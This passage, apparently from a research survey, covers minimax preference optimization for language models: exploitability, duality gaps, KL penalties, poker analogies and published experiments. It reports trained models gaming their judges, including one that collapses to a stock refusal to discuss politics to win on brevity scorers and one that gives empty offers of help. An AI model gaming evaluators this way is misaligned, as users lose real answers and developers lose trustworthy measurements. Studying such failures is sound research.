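At τ = 0.1, the penalized minimax policy is easier to beat than the untrained reference, against which the strongest opponent wins 55% of the time. Training has cut B, the only response that beats C, from 30% to 17%. Swapping the probabilities of A and B in the reference changes the policy at τ = 0.1 to 49% A, 37% B and 14% C. So the choice of reference still matters, and its effect disappears only as the penalty becomes very weak.

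Ma and colleagues show that with a penalty of this general kind, the equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the preference matrix. Small errors in the estimated win rates therefore cause only limited errors in the policy, and a stronger penalty tightens that limit. A developer has to weigh this stability against greater dependence on the reference.

### Answers that change from one draw to the next

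Pásztor and colleagues object that a policy that has to randomize may be undesirable where users need consistent and decisive answers. Two people who ask the same question could get different advice.

When one answer is clearly right, though, most judges will prefer it to each alternative, so the minimax policy always gives it. Randomness can even help a user who asks again. In the running example, a user who likes A best has a 56% chance of seeing it within two draws from the balanced mixture and a 70% chance within three, but would never see it from a model that always answers C.

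A developer who rules out random answers can still pick the single response whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest. Voting theorists call this the Simpson–Kramer rule. In the uneven cycle, A loses to C 60% of the time, B loses to A 65% and C loses to B 75%, so the rule picks A. In a cycle made by three consistent groups, it always picks the favourite of the largest group, because everyone outside that group prefers the response that beats it. The strongest opponent wins between 50% and 66.7% of the time, depending on the group's size. Pásztor and colleagues use this response as the first move of their Leader-Follower method, then use a second policy to try to improve on it.

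### Whether language models can mix

A minimax policy is useful only if the model gives its answers with the right probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested this with three models from commercial laboratories (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). In most of the tests, the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

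One task had no opponent. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, for nine probabilities between 1% and 99%. In some runs the model could also call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Foster measured how far the frequency of each choice was from the stated probability, averaged over the nine cases:

| Model | Error without the tool (points) | Error with the tool (points) |
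|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Because the samples were finite, even perfect randomization would show an error of about 2.5 points for the three commercial models and 1.3 for the others. With the tool, all six models had errors close to these. Without it, they nearly always chose the more likely letter when the two probabilities differed. Reasoning made this worse for Qwen3.8, whose error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately.

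Models did not choose randomly when shown their own earlier choices either. When the prompt asked for an even split, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. An opponent who sees the earlier choices could predict the next one most of the time.

In the second task, the models had to work out the probabilities themselves in a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster raised the first player's prize for one of the matches. This leaves the first player's equilibrium mix at 50–50, because that mix depends only on the opponent's prizes.

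All six models favored the option with the larger prize instead. When that prize was largest, they chose that option in 95% to 99.7% of replies, as 96% of people had in an earlier experiment. In the replies that Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the models calculated the equilibrium correctly but chose a single option anyway. One of Gemma 4's replies explained the choice with "But since I have to pick one".

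The randomizer helped less here because the models did not always use it. Gemma 4 drew a random number in only 7% of the decisions with unequal prizes. Against four of the six models, an opponent who knew their habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Foster found no statistically clear gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

These results suggest that asking for a minimax policy in the prompt is unlikely to produce one. They are less relevant to training, which changes the probabilities of the answers directly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by self-play on cyclic preferences among three colours, and it ended up naming each colour about a third of the time. That test used one prompt and one-word answers, so it is weak evidence about longer responses or about models that reason before answering.

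The performance of even a well-trained mixture depends on how the developer samples from the model. Lowering the temperature setting concentrates probability on the most likely words, which makes answers more predictable. If A, B and C were single words, a temperature of 0.5 would turn the minimax policy of the uneven cycle, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), into about (0.66, 0.11, 0.24), and always answering C would beat it 54% of the time. At temperature zero the model would always answer A, the hardest response to beat in this cycle. But if the second and third groups swapped sizes, the minimax policy would give C most often, so at temperature zero the model would always answer C, which loses to B 65% of the time.

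## How to measure how badly a policy can be beaten

A win rate against the reference measures a policy against a single opponent. To learn how badly the policy can lose, a developer has to find the opponent that does best against it. Exploitability is how far that opponent's win rate lies above 50%:

e(π) = max_ν W(ν, π) − 1/2.

A minimax policy has an exploitability of zero, because no opponent wins more than half the time against it. The maximum is 50 percentage points, for a policy that some response beats every time.

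*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007), a paper about poker programs, defines exploitability for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst result falls below the value of the game, which is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly. Here the value is 50%, and a policy's worst win rate is 100% minus its strongest opponent's win rate against it, so the two definitions give the same number.

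### Exploitability and the duality gap

Papers on language models often use the duality gap instead:

DualGap(π) = max_ν W(ν, π) − min_ν W(π, ν).

This is the strongest opponent's win rate minus the policy's own worst win rate. Since W(π, ν) = 1 − W(ν, π), the worst win rate is 1 − max_ν W(ν, π), and therefore

DualGap(π) = 2 max_ν W(ν, π) − 1 = 2 e(π).

If some opponent beats a policy 60% of the time, the policy has an exploitability of 10 points and a duality gap of 20.

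Some papers include the KL penalty in the payoffs when computing the gap, which gives a different number under the same name. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this and calls a small gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". With the penalty included, the penalized minimax policy for the running example has a gap of zero at τ = 0.1, yet always answering C beats it 57% of the time. All the figures below leave the penalty out.

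Write W(y, π) for the win rate of always answering y against π. Any opponent's win rate is an average of these numbers, so, as before, the strongest opponent can always be a single response, and a developer only has to find the largest W(y, π). In the running example, the earlier formula for W(y), with π as the opponent, gives

e(π) = 1/6 × the largest of π(A) − π(B), π(B) − π(C) and π(C) − π(A).

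The three differences correspond to opponents that always answer C, A and B, respectively. For the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), they are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. The largest is 0.3, so the reference's exploitability is 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points, and its strongest opponent always answers C.

The strongest opponent can choose a different response for each prompt, so the developer finds the highest win rate against the policy on each prompt and averages these rates.

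### Win rate and exploitability in the running example

The table compares the policies that training with a KL penalty and the minimax calculation produced earlier:

| Policy | A, B, C | Win rate against μ | Exploitability (points) | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference μ | 60%, 30%, 10% | 50.0% | 5.0 | always C |
| Trained, τ = 0.1 | 73.9%, 11.5%, 14.6% | 52.2% | 10.4 | always C |
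| Trained, τ = 0.01 | 53.1%, 0.0%, 46.9% | 54.1% | 8.9 | always C |
| Always C | 0%, 0%, 100% | 55.0% | 16.7 | always B |
| Minimax | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 50.0% | 0 | none |

The policy at τ = 0.1 beats the reference but is about twice as exploitable. A developer who looks only at the win rate against μ misses this added risk.

As the penalty weakens, the win rate against μ only rises, but exploitability moves up and down. It is 5.7 points at τ = 1 and peaks at about 12.7 points near τ = 0.035, because training removes B, the only response that beats C, while A is still gaining probability. Below that, C takes probability from A, so an opponent that always answers C wins less often. Exploitability falls to 5.6 points at τ ≈ 0.0067, where the policy answers A one third of the time and C two thirds. With a still weaker penalty, the strongest opponent becomes the one that always answers B,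 and exploitability rises steeply to 16.7 points. A developer who measured exploitability at two values of τ and interpolated could easily miss both the peak and the dip.

### What a high win rate guarantees

A win rate against μ does rule out heavy losses to opponents that resemble μ. Suppose π wins against μ with probability w, and take an opponent ν that never gives any response more than K times as often as μ does, so that ν(y) ≤ K μ(y) for every y. None of the terms in the sum for W(ν, π) is negative, so

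W(ν, π) = Σ_y ν(y) W(y, π) ≤ K Σ_y μ(y) W(y, π) = K W(μ, π) = K (1 − w).

If the policy wins 95% of the time against μ, an opponent with K = 4 wins at most 4 × 5% = 20% of the time, and no opponent with K up to 10 can win a majority. If the policy wins only 55% of the time against μ, the limit for K = 4 is 4 × 45% = 180%, which rules nothing out, and the guarantee against losing a majority covers only opponents with K below 1.11. In the running example, always answering C wins 55% against μ. The guarantee doesn't cover the opponent that always answers B, because that opponent gives B 3.3 times as often as the reference does.

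Nobody can improve the limit without more information about the preferences. Suppose the reference gives one response 5% of the time, and this response always beats π, while π always beats everything else the reference gives, so w is 95%. An opponent with K = 4 can give that response 20% of the time and wins exactly 20%. An opponent with K = 20 can give it every time and never loses.

The limit applies to best-of-n sampling from the reference. No rule for picking among the n draws can make a response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference, so K is at most n. A policy that wins 95% of the time against the reference therefore loses at most 20% of the time to best-of-4 sampling, even if the opponent always picks the draw that does best against the policy.

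The bound also applies to an opponent trained against π with a KL penalty and μ as the anchor. By the closed form, K is at most e^(1/τ) for this opponent. At τ = 1, the opponent wins at most 13.6% of the time against the same policy. At τ = 0.1, the factor is so large that the bound no longer limits the win rate.

Trained models can exceed any useful K without looking very different from the reference, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a model makes each of 200 words only 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. The bound is still useful if only a few answers exceed K. If an opponent exceeds K on a share s of its answers, its win rate is at most K(1 − w) + s, even if it wins with all of those answers. With K = 4, w = 95% and s = 5%, the limit is 25%.

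A policy π's win rate against the reference μ can therefore hide its losses to responses that μ rarely gives. A response that μ gives once in 10,000 draws has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test with 1,000 comparisons. Even if it beats π every time, it lowers π's win rate against μ by only 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent that always gives it wins every comparison.

### Capping exploitability

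A developer who cares mostly about the reference can still limit the damage from other opponents. The idea is to maximize the win rate against μ among the policies whose exploitability is at most some cap e. With a known preference matrix this is a linear program:

- maximize Σ_y π(y) W(y),
- subject to Σ_z π(z) P(y beats z) ≤ 1/2 + e for every response y,
- with probabilities that add up to 1.

A cap of zero gives a minimax policy, and a cap of 50 points gives the best response to μ. Between them, the running example gives:

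| Cap (points) | Best policy under the cap (A, B, C) | Win rate against μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 2.5 | 33.3%, 18.3%, 48.3% | 52.0% |
| 5.0 | 33.3%, 3.3%, 63.3% | 54.0% |
| 5.6 | 33.3%, 0%, 66.7% | 54.4% |
| 8.3 | 25%, 0%, 75% | 54.6% |
| 16.7 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 55.0% |

The policy (1/3, 0, 2/3) gains 4.4 of the 5 points of win rate that always answering C would gain, with a third of the exploitability. Up to that policy, each added point of exploitability raises the win rate by 0.8 points. Beyond it, the policy no longer includes B, so the developer can only swap A for C, and each added point of exploitability raises the win rate by just 0.05 points.

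At a cap of 5 points, the policy is no easier to beat than the reference and still wins 54% against it. Training with a penalty does worse at most settings. At τ = 0.01 it gives a win rate of 54.1% with an exploitability of 8.9, and the even split between A and C wins 54.2% with an exploitability of 8.3. The policy (1/3, 0, 2/3) is better than both on each measure. Training at τ ≈ 0.0067 produces almost exactly this policy, but a developer would have to measure exploitability to notice.

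### The idea in game-playing programs

A program that builds a model of its opponent and plays the best response to it loses badly when the model is wrong. To limit this loss, McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had their program choose its best response from ε-safe strategies, whose expected payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game. As it plays, the program raises ε when its expected payoff was above the value of the game and lowers ε when it was below, with a small extra allowance that fades over time. In effect, it risks its past winnings, and they proved that its long-run average payoff is at least the value of the game.

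Adding the safety rule to 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from a public competition, each of which tries to predict the opponent's next move, significantly raised the scores of 15 and significantly lowered none. The weaker programs gained most, since their predictions failed most often. Playing only for safety did poorly in the competition, where the program that chose its moves at random, which is the minimax strategy in rock-paper-scissors, finished 20th of 25.

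Johanson and colleagues regarded the linear program for ε-safe strategies as infeasible even for games of moderate size, and proposed a method that scales to poker. They give the example of a player who knows an earlier version of a rival program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the same way. The player then prepares for an opponent that follows the known strategy with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. In the terms used here, the player picks the policy that maximizes

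p W(π, μ) + (1 − p) min_ν W(π, ν).

The result is called a restricted Nash response, and it solves the capped problem when the cap equals its own exploitability. Let π be a restricted Nash response with exploitability e. If another policy with exploitability of at most e had a higher win rate against μ, it would score higher on the first term and at least as high on the second, so π would not maximize the objective.

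In the running example, the method yields the minimax policy when p is below 55.6%, (1/3, 0, 2/3) when p is between 55.6% and 95.2%, and always C when p is higher. A developer who expects to face the reference in 60% to 90% of comparisons needs only a rough estimate of p, because the policy is the same throughout that range. Caps between 0 and 5.6 points correspond to p = 55.6% exactly, where several policies tie.

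### The trade-off measured in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested both approaches on two-player limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they computed strategies in a simplified version that has 6.5 billion states and treats similar hands as identical. To build each best response, they typically recorded 5 million hands of a target program, estimated how often it folded, called or raised in each situation, and computed the best reply to those frequencies. For the restricted responses, they chose p so that exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

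They then played every strategy in the full game against all seven target programs and against CFR5, a program that plays close to an equilibrium. The table gives average winnings in millibets per hand:

| Target program | Best response, against its target | Best response, against all eight | Restricted response, against its target | Restricted response, against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
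| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The best responses won the most against most of their targets but lost or barely broke even on average. The restricted responses won less against the weak programs A60 and A80 and about as much against the three S programs, and they all won on average. As in the running example, Johanson and colleagues found that winning slightly less against the target removed most of the exploitability.

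Small errors in the model of the opponent also mattered less for restricted responses than for best responses. S1239 and S1399 come from the same algorithm and differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 did. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, 6 less than the restricted response to S1239 did.

The restricted responses compare less favourably with CFR5, which averaged 56 without trying to exploit anyone. Three of the seven did worse than that. Their advantage appeared when a program could choose among several of them. Johanson and colleagues let an algorithm pick among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two outside programs that none of the four targeted, the restricted set won more than the near-equilibrium program, and the set of plain best responses did poorly.

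Results against a few opponents are a poor guide to exploitability, as A60 illustrates. It lost more than 2,000 millibets per hand to its strongest known opponent, almost three times what a player loses by always folding. Yet it lost only 93 per hand to CFR5, and it beat all six best responses to other programs.

### Measuring a real model

A developer can tabulate three responses, but not the 10⁸⁰⁰ possible 200-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Even in games, finding a strategy's exact worst case takes a lot of computation, because conventional methods have to go through every state of the game (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*). For a language model, the developer has to train or build an opponent and see how often it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent may exist.

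How far below the truth it lies depends on the opponent. Different opponents have these win rates against the policy that always answers C in the running example:

| Opponent | Win rate against always C |
|---|---|
| The reference | 45.0% |
| Trained against it with a KL penalty, τ = 1 | 47.3% |
| Best of 4 draws from the reference | 60.5% |
| Trained against it with a KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 63.6% |
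| Best of 8 draws from the reference | 65.4% |
| Always B | 66.7% |

A developer who tried only the opponent with the strong penalty would conclude that nothing beats the policy. Best-of-n sampling is an easy first test because it needs no training, and here eight draws come close to the true maximum. But it is unlikely to find a response that the reference almost never gives.

Finding a better attack can greatly raise the lower bound on how badly a policy can be beaten, as happened in poker. Before 2007, the highest known winnings against the program PsOpti4 were 75 millibets per hand. Johanson and colleagues then computed a best response that won 137 against the same program.

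A policy can look safe because the adversary's training failed. If a developer's adversarial runs end with win rates below 50%, as some of Zhang and Ranganath's training runs did, the measured exploitability is zero, even if the true value is higher.

A measure of how badly a policy can be beaten means little without a description of the opponents. A useful report would name the model the opponents started from, the penalty that limited them, the number of runs and the judge. It would also say whether the opponent reads the policy's answer before replying, since an opponent that does can beat even a minimax policy. Cai and colleagues define the gap over a stated class of policies and limit their analysis to policies that can give the same responses as the reference.

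Sampling noise can make a policy look more exploitable than it is. Suppose a developer tests a perfect minimax policy against 20 opponents, with 400 comparisons each. Every true win rate is 50%, but each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 54.7% on average. The developer would report an exploitability of almost 5 points when the true value is zero. Testing the winning opponent again on fresh comparisons removes this bias.

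### When the preference model is wrong

An automated judge makes most of these comparisons, and a trained opponent will exploit the judge's mistakes as readily as the policy's real weaknesses. If the judge prefers some bad answer 90% of the time, an opponent that always gives that answer will make the policy look exploitable by 40 points, even if people would almost always prefer the policy's answers. The lower bound applies to the judge's preferences, and to people's preferences only to the extent that the judge agrees with them.

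Errors in the judge can also hide a policy's weakness. Suppose the judge in the running example is right about every pair except B and C, where it estimates that B wins 46.7% of the time, not 66.7%. According to this judge, C beats both other responses, so "always C" is the minimax policy and has zero exploitability, but its true exploitability is 16.7 points. The judge still looks accurate on ordinary data because pairs of B and C make up only 6% of the pairs drawn from the reference. Its root-mean-square error over all pairs drawn from the reference is 4.9 points.

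Hosseini and colleagues make this relationship precise. They call the average of π(y)/μ(y) over a policy's own responses its coverage. It is 1 for the reference and rises as a policy concentrates on responses that the reference seldom gives. For "always C" it is 10, and for "always B" it is 3.3. If the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs from μ is ε, their proof shows that its error on a match between ν and π is at most

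ε × √(coverage of ν × coverage of π).

For B against C this gives 4.9 × 5.8, or about 28 points, compared with the actual error of 20.

They use the bound to analyze two algorithms that draw responses from the reference and approximate a minimax policy over them with an imperfect judge. With enough draws, the true duality gap is at most 3ε or 5ε times the largest coverage any policy can have, which is one divided by the probability of the reference's rarest response. In the running example that limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

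A different algorithm could not do much better, because the judge's data do not contain the missing information. Hosseini and colleagues prove this with a reference that gives many responses equally often. With 100 responses, for example, the judge might think that the first beats each of the others 66.7% of the time and that the rest tie. In reality, the first response might beat the second every time, or only 33.3% of the time. In both cases the judge is wrong about one pair out of 4,950, and the overall error is less than half a point. But a policy that does well in one case does badly in the other, and any algorithm's policy has an exploitability of at least 8.3 points in one of them. Their experiments measure win rates against fixed reference answers, so they do not show how large the gap was for the two algorithms' policies.

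To separate a real weakness from a judge's error, a developer can collect human judgments on the comparisons the opponent wins. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train language models to find the comparisons where human judgments are most needed. They train several preference models on the same data and treat disagreement among them, measured by the variance of their predictions, as a sign of likely error. One language model writes an answer that keeps the disagreement low, and a second writes an alternative that makes it as high as possible. In small experiments with synthetic preferences in place of human ones, the trained pair found more comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict than the untrained models did, on prompts held out of training.

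This search maximizes disagreement, so it does not measure exploitability, but its results can show which of an opponent's wins are worth rechecking. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that it misses errors that all the preference models share. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors.

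## Experiments that compare best responses with minimax policies

A direct comparison needs two policies trained from the same model, one to beat a fixed reference and one to approach the minimax policy. It also needs the strongest opponent that researchers can find for each policy. Published experiments include only some of these elements. Most report win rates against a fixed opponent or among a few models, which give at best a lower bound on exploitability.

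### A cycle built into the task

If researchers design the cycle, they know what the minimax policy is and can check whether training finds it. Swamy and colleagues did this with simulated control tasks. They combined the preferences of several groups of judges so that no single reward function could explain the combined preferences, then compared two ways of learning from them. In their self-play method, the policy makes several attempts at a task and a preference model compares the attempts in pairs. Each attempt's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The other method fits a reward model to the comparisons and trains the policy to get high rewards.

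Self-play consistently found the minimax policy across problem instances. The reward-model method always ended with a deterministic policy, as expected, because fitted scores almost never tie exactly and the response with the highest score gets all the probability. In an even 2/3 cycle, any deterministic policy has an exploitability of 16.7 points. The methods behaved as the theory predicts when a cycle exists, but the experiment does not show how often language models face one.

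### Training against a fixed opponent or a moving one

The researchers who introduced the Nash-MD-PG method in 2023 trained language models both ways and then compared all of them with each other. The models summarized Reddit posts. Each trained against an opponent that blended the current model with the initial one, which was also the reference for the KL penalty. A setting β controlled the blend. The opponent's probability for each next word was proportional to

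(current model's probability)^(1−β) × (initial model's probability)^β.

At β = 1 the opponent is the fixed initial model, so the run aims for the penalized best response. At β = 0 the model trains against itself. A preference model with 3 billion parameters supplied the training signal, and a much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the final matches:

| Training opponent | Win rate against the initial model | Win rate against the β = 1 run |
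|---|---|---|
| Fixed initial model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 65.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 83.7% |
| Itself (β = 0) | 98.3% | 78.9% |
| None (reward model) | 99.0% | 85.2% |

The β = 1 run lost to every other trained model, and its exploitability according to this judge is at least 35.2 points. No model in the tournament beat the β = 0.125 run more than half the time.

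Cyclic preferences probably don't explain this result, though it looks like strong evidence against training on a fixed opponent. The β = 1 run also had the lowest win rate against the initial model, the one opponent it trained to beat. If we assume the Bradley-Terry model and use the middle column to predict the last one, we get 62.5%, 80%, 77%, 78% and 86%, all within about seven points of the measured win rates. So the β = 1 run seems mainly to have produced a weaker summarizer than the others.

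Even without a cycle, training against a fixed opponent rewards further improvement only weakly once the model nearly always wins. Under Bradley-Terry, a small improvement in a response's score raises its win rate in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current win rate. This factor is 0.054 at p = 94.3% and 0.25 against an equal opponent, so the same improvement raises the win rate about 4.7 times as much in self-play, while the KL penalty is the same. The β = 1 run may have reached the optimum of its own objective. The self-play model won 4 points more against the initial model, but at the penalty strength of 0.008 used for both runs, that gain offsets the penalty on at most 5 units of extra KL divergence.

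Choosing a model by its win rate against the initial model is also risky. In the tournament, the reward-trained model had the highest such win rate, at 99.0%, yet the β = 0.125 run beat it 59.8% of the time. Differences of less than a point near 99% are a poor basis for choosing between models.

The researchers cautioned that they had not tuned each method separately and did not mean to prove any of them superior.

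### Reward-trained, Nash-trained and Leader-Follower models

Pásztor and colleagues compared reward training and Nash training with their own Leader-Follower method, in which a Leader answers the prompt and a Follower tries to produce an answer that judges prefer to the Leader's. A single model plays both parts. As Follower, it sees the prompt, the Leader's answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" Training rewards the Leader for answers that still win after the Follower has replied.

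All of the trained models started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. For reward training the researchers used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes a score, and for Nash training they used Nash-MD-PG. The table gives the win rate of the row over the column:

| | Base | Reward-trained | Nash-trained | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | – | 40.7% | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.0% |
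| **Reward-trained** | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% | 34.4% |
| **Nash-trained** | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| **Leader** | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – | 39.5% |
| **Follower** | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% | – |

The judge was a set of five scoring models, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with lower values counting as better for the last two. The win probability of one answer over another was the share of the five that scored it at least as high. Each scorer ranks answers consistently, but their combined preferences can form cycles, like those of the annotator groups in the running example. For every validation prompt, Pásztor and colleagues took five answers from each of four models. They found at least one cycle among the 20 answers on 57% of the prompts. This figure alone does not show that any prompt lacked a Condorcet winner. The scorers'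 accuracy on held-out human ratings ranged from 59% for coherence to 78% for verbosity, so some of the cycles may come from scoring errors.

The same five scorers judged the answers in training and in the final tournament, so a model could score well by exploiting their quirks. The reward-trained model did this by collapsing to a stock apology for being "unable to engage in conversations about political topics". This reply is short and simple, so it beat the base model 84.6% of the time on verbosity and 89.2% on complexity. It won only 32.2% of the time on helpfulness, but its average win rate over the five scorers was still above 59%.

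The reward-trained model also poorly approximates a best response to the base model. Its training maximized the average of the five scores rather than the average win probability, and it won less often against the base model than the Nash-trained model did.

### Choosing settings by the win rate over the base model

Pásztor and colleagues selected their models by win rate over the base model, so the selection was itself a search for a best response to the base model among the finished runs. For Nash-MD-PG, they tried β values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and selected 0.75. If β has the same meaning as in the 2023 experiments, the "Nash-trained" model learned against an opponent closer to the base model than to itself, which is a compromise between best-response and self-play training. The tournament does not include a run at either extreme.

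In a test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers varied how heavily training weighted the Follower's performance relative to the Leader's. With equal weights, the Leader beat the base model 85.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% to 77.1% for the other weights, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would have released it. But it answered every prompt with a short, uninformative offer to help if the user gave more details.

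### Lower bounds from the tournaments

Each tournament gives a lower bound on a model's exploitability, namely the highest win rate that any other entrant reached against it, minus 50%. Pásztor and colleagues also ran tournaments with models trained from the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5, which allows a comparison across sizes:

| Base model | Reward-trained: win rate over base | Reward-trained: exploitability at least | Nash-trained: win rate over base | Nash-trained: exploitability at least |
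|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 59.3% | 15.6 points | 72.1% | 9.4 points |
| 1.5B | 59.9% | 32.5 points | 79.1% | 1.1 points |
| 3B | 58.8% | 32.7 points | 80.1% | 0 points |

The reward-trained models' win rates over the base barely changed with size, while the lower bound on their exploitability doubled, partly because the opponents improved. The zero in the last row means only that none of the five other entrants beat the Nash-trained model more than half the time, and none of them had been trained specifically to beat it.

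At the two larger sizes, the results also don't fit a single scale of quality. Based on the win rates over the base, Bradley-Terry predicts that the Nash-trained model beats the reward-trained one 72% of the time at 1.5B and 74% at 3B, but it won 80.3% and 82.7% of the time. It beat the base less often, 79.1% and 80.1% of the time, although the reward-trained model beats the base. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but only by 1.2 and 2.6 points, which could be noise. The three models don't form a cycle at either size.

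The reward-trained model's collapse at 0.5B allows one more test, in which the base model becomes a stronger opponent by making several attempts. Pásztor and colleagues gave each model several attempts at a prompt, picked one scorer at random, and counted each model's best attempt on that scorer. The reward-trained model gains nothing from extra attempts because it repeats itself. Its win rate over the base model fell from 59.4% with one attempt each to 33.8% with five. This overstates ordinary exploitability, since the best attempt is chosen knowing which scorer will judge it, and an opponent normally does not know this. The Nash-trained model's win rate hardly changed, from 72.6% to 71.8%, while the Leader-Follower model's rose from 73.8% to 76.5%.

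### What the Follower's win rate measures

The Follower beat its own Leader 60.5% of the time, but this doesn't show that the Leader has an exploitability of 10.5 points. Exploitability is measured against an opponent who cannot see the policy's answer, whereas the Follower sees the Leader's. In the running example, an opponent who can see the answer wins two times in three even against the minimax policy, so the Follower could win 60.5% of the time even if the Leader were a perfect minimax policy.

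Against the other models in the tournament, the Follower improved its own Leader's answer, and the judge compared the result with an answer the Follower had never seen. The Leader and Follower together therefore act as an ordinary policy that takes a prompt and returns a response. This makes the Follower's 59.4% win rate over the Nash-trained model a valid lower bound, which is the source of the 9.4 points in the table.

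Reading the opponent's answer turned out to help very little. In a separate test, the Follower read and revised the answers of the other models directly:

| Opponent | Follower has not read the opponent's answer | Follower has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Reward-trained | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Nash-trained | 59.4% | 60.0% |

If the Follower had learned to counter specific answers, as it is supposed to in theory, the right-hand column should be clearly higher. The gains of less than a point suggest that it mostly learned to write better second drafts. If so, an ordinary opponent might beat the Leader about as often as the Follower does, but no match in the tournament tests this.

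The Follower's advantage over the Nash-trained model also disappeared in the larger models, with win rates of 51.1% at 1.5B and 49.3% at 3B. The Follower still beat its own Leader about 69% of the time at both sizes. The Nash-trained model beat the Leader 62.3% of the time at 1.5B and 63.8% at 3B.

The Follower is useful in a way that exploitability does not measure. In the even cycle, each of its replies moves one step round the cycle, so a user who likes A best and keeps asking has a 67% chance of seeing A by the second answer and is certain to see it by the third. With independent draws from the minimax policy, the chances are 56% and 70%.

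Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for answer length. The starting model won 8.8% of comparisons, the Leader 35.0%, and the Follower 44.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, the Leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the Follower dropped to 61.9%. Neither benchmark measures exploitability, because AlpacaEval uses a fixed opponent and IFEval has none.

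### A minimax mixture over sampled answers

Training adds several complications to these comparisons, such as failed optimization and the choice of penalty. Hosseini and colleagues avoid them by leaving the model unchanged and working only with answers it has already produced. Their main algorithm, Best-of-Nash, handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model.
2. Use a preference model to estimate the win probability for each pair.
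3. Solve the linear program for the minimax mixture over the N responses.
4. Draw the final answer from that mixture.

With N = 64, the second step needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates. It starts with equal probabilities, raises the probability of responses that do well against the current mixture, and returns the average of all the mixtures from these updates.

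The earlier bound on the duality gap, 3ε times the largest possible coverage, does not apply to the experiments. Its proof requires N to be at least 4 log(2/ε) times that coverage. At N = 64 and ε = 0.05, this condition holds only if every possible response has a probability of at least 23%, so the model could have at most four different answers to a prompt. The construction guarantees only that, according to the preference model, none of the 64 sampled responses beats the mixture more than half the time.

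The bound is also worse than the one for reward models. Hosseini and colleagues note that with a single reward, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of the target policy's coverage. With a coverage of 100, the factor is 10 instead of 100. An algorithm that allows for cyclic preferences therefore needs a base model whose samples cover the possible answers much better.

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated responses to 100 prompts from each of three datasets. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each response with a fixed response from the dataset, in both orders. If its two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie, worth half a win. On HelpSteer2, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 44.1% for a single sampled response to 68.8%.

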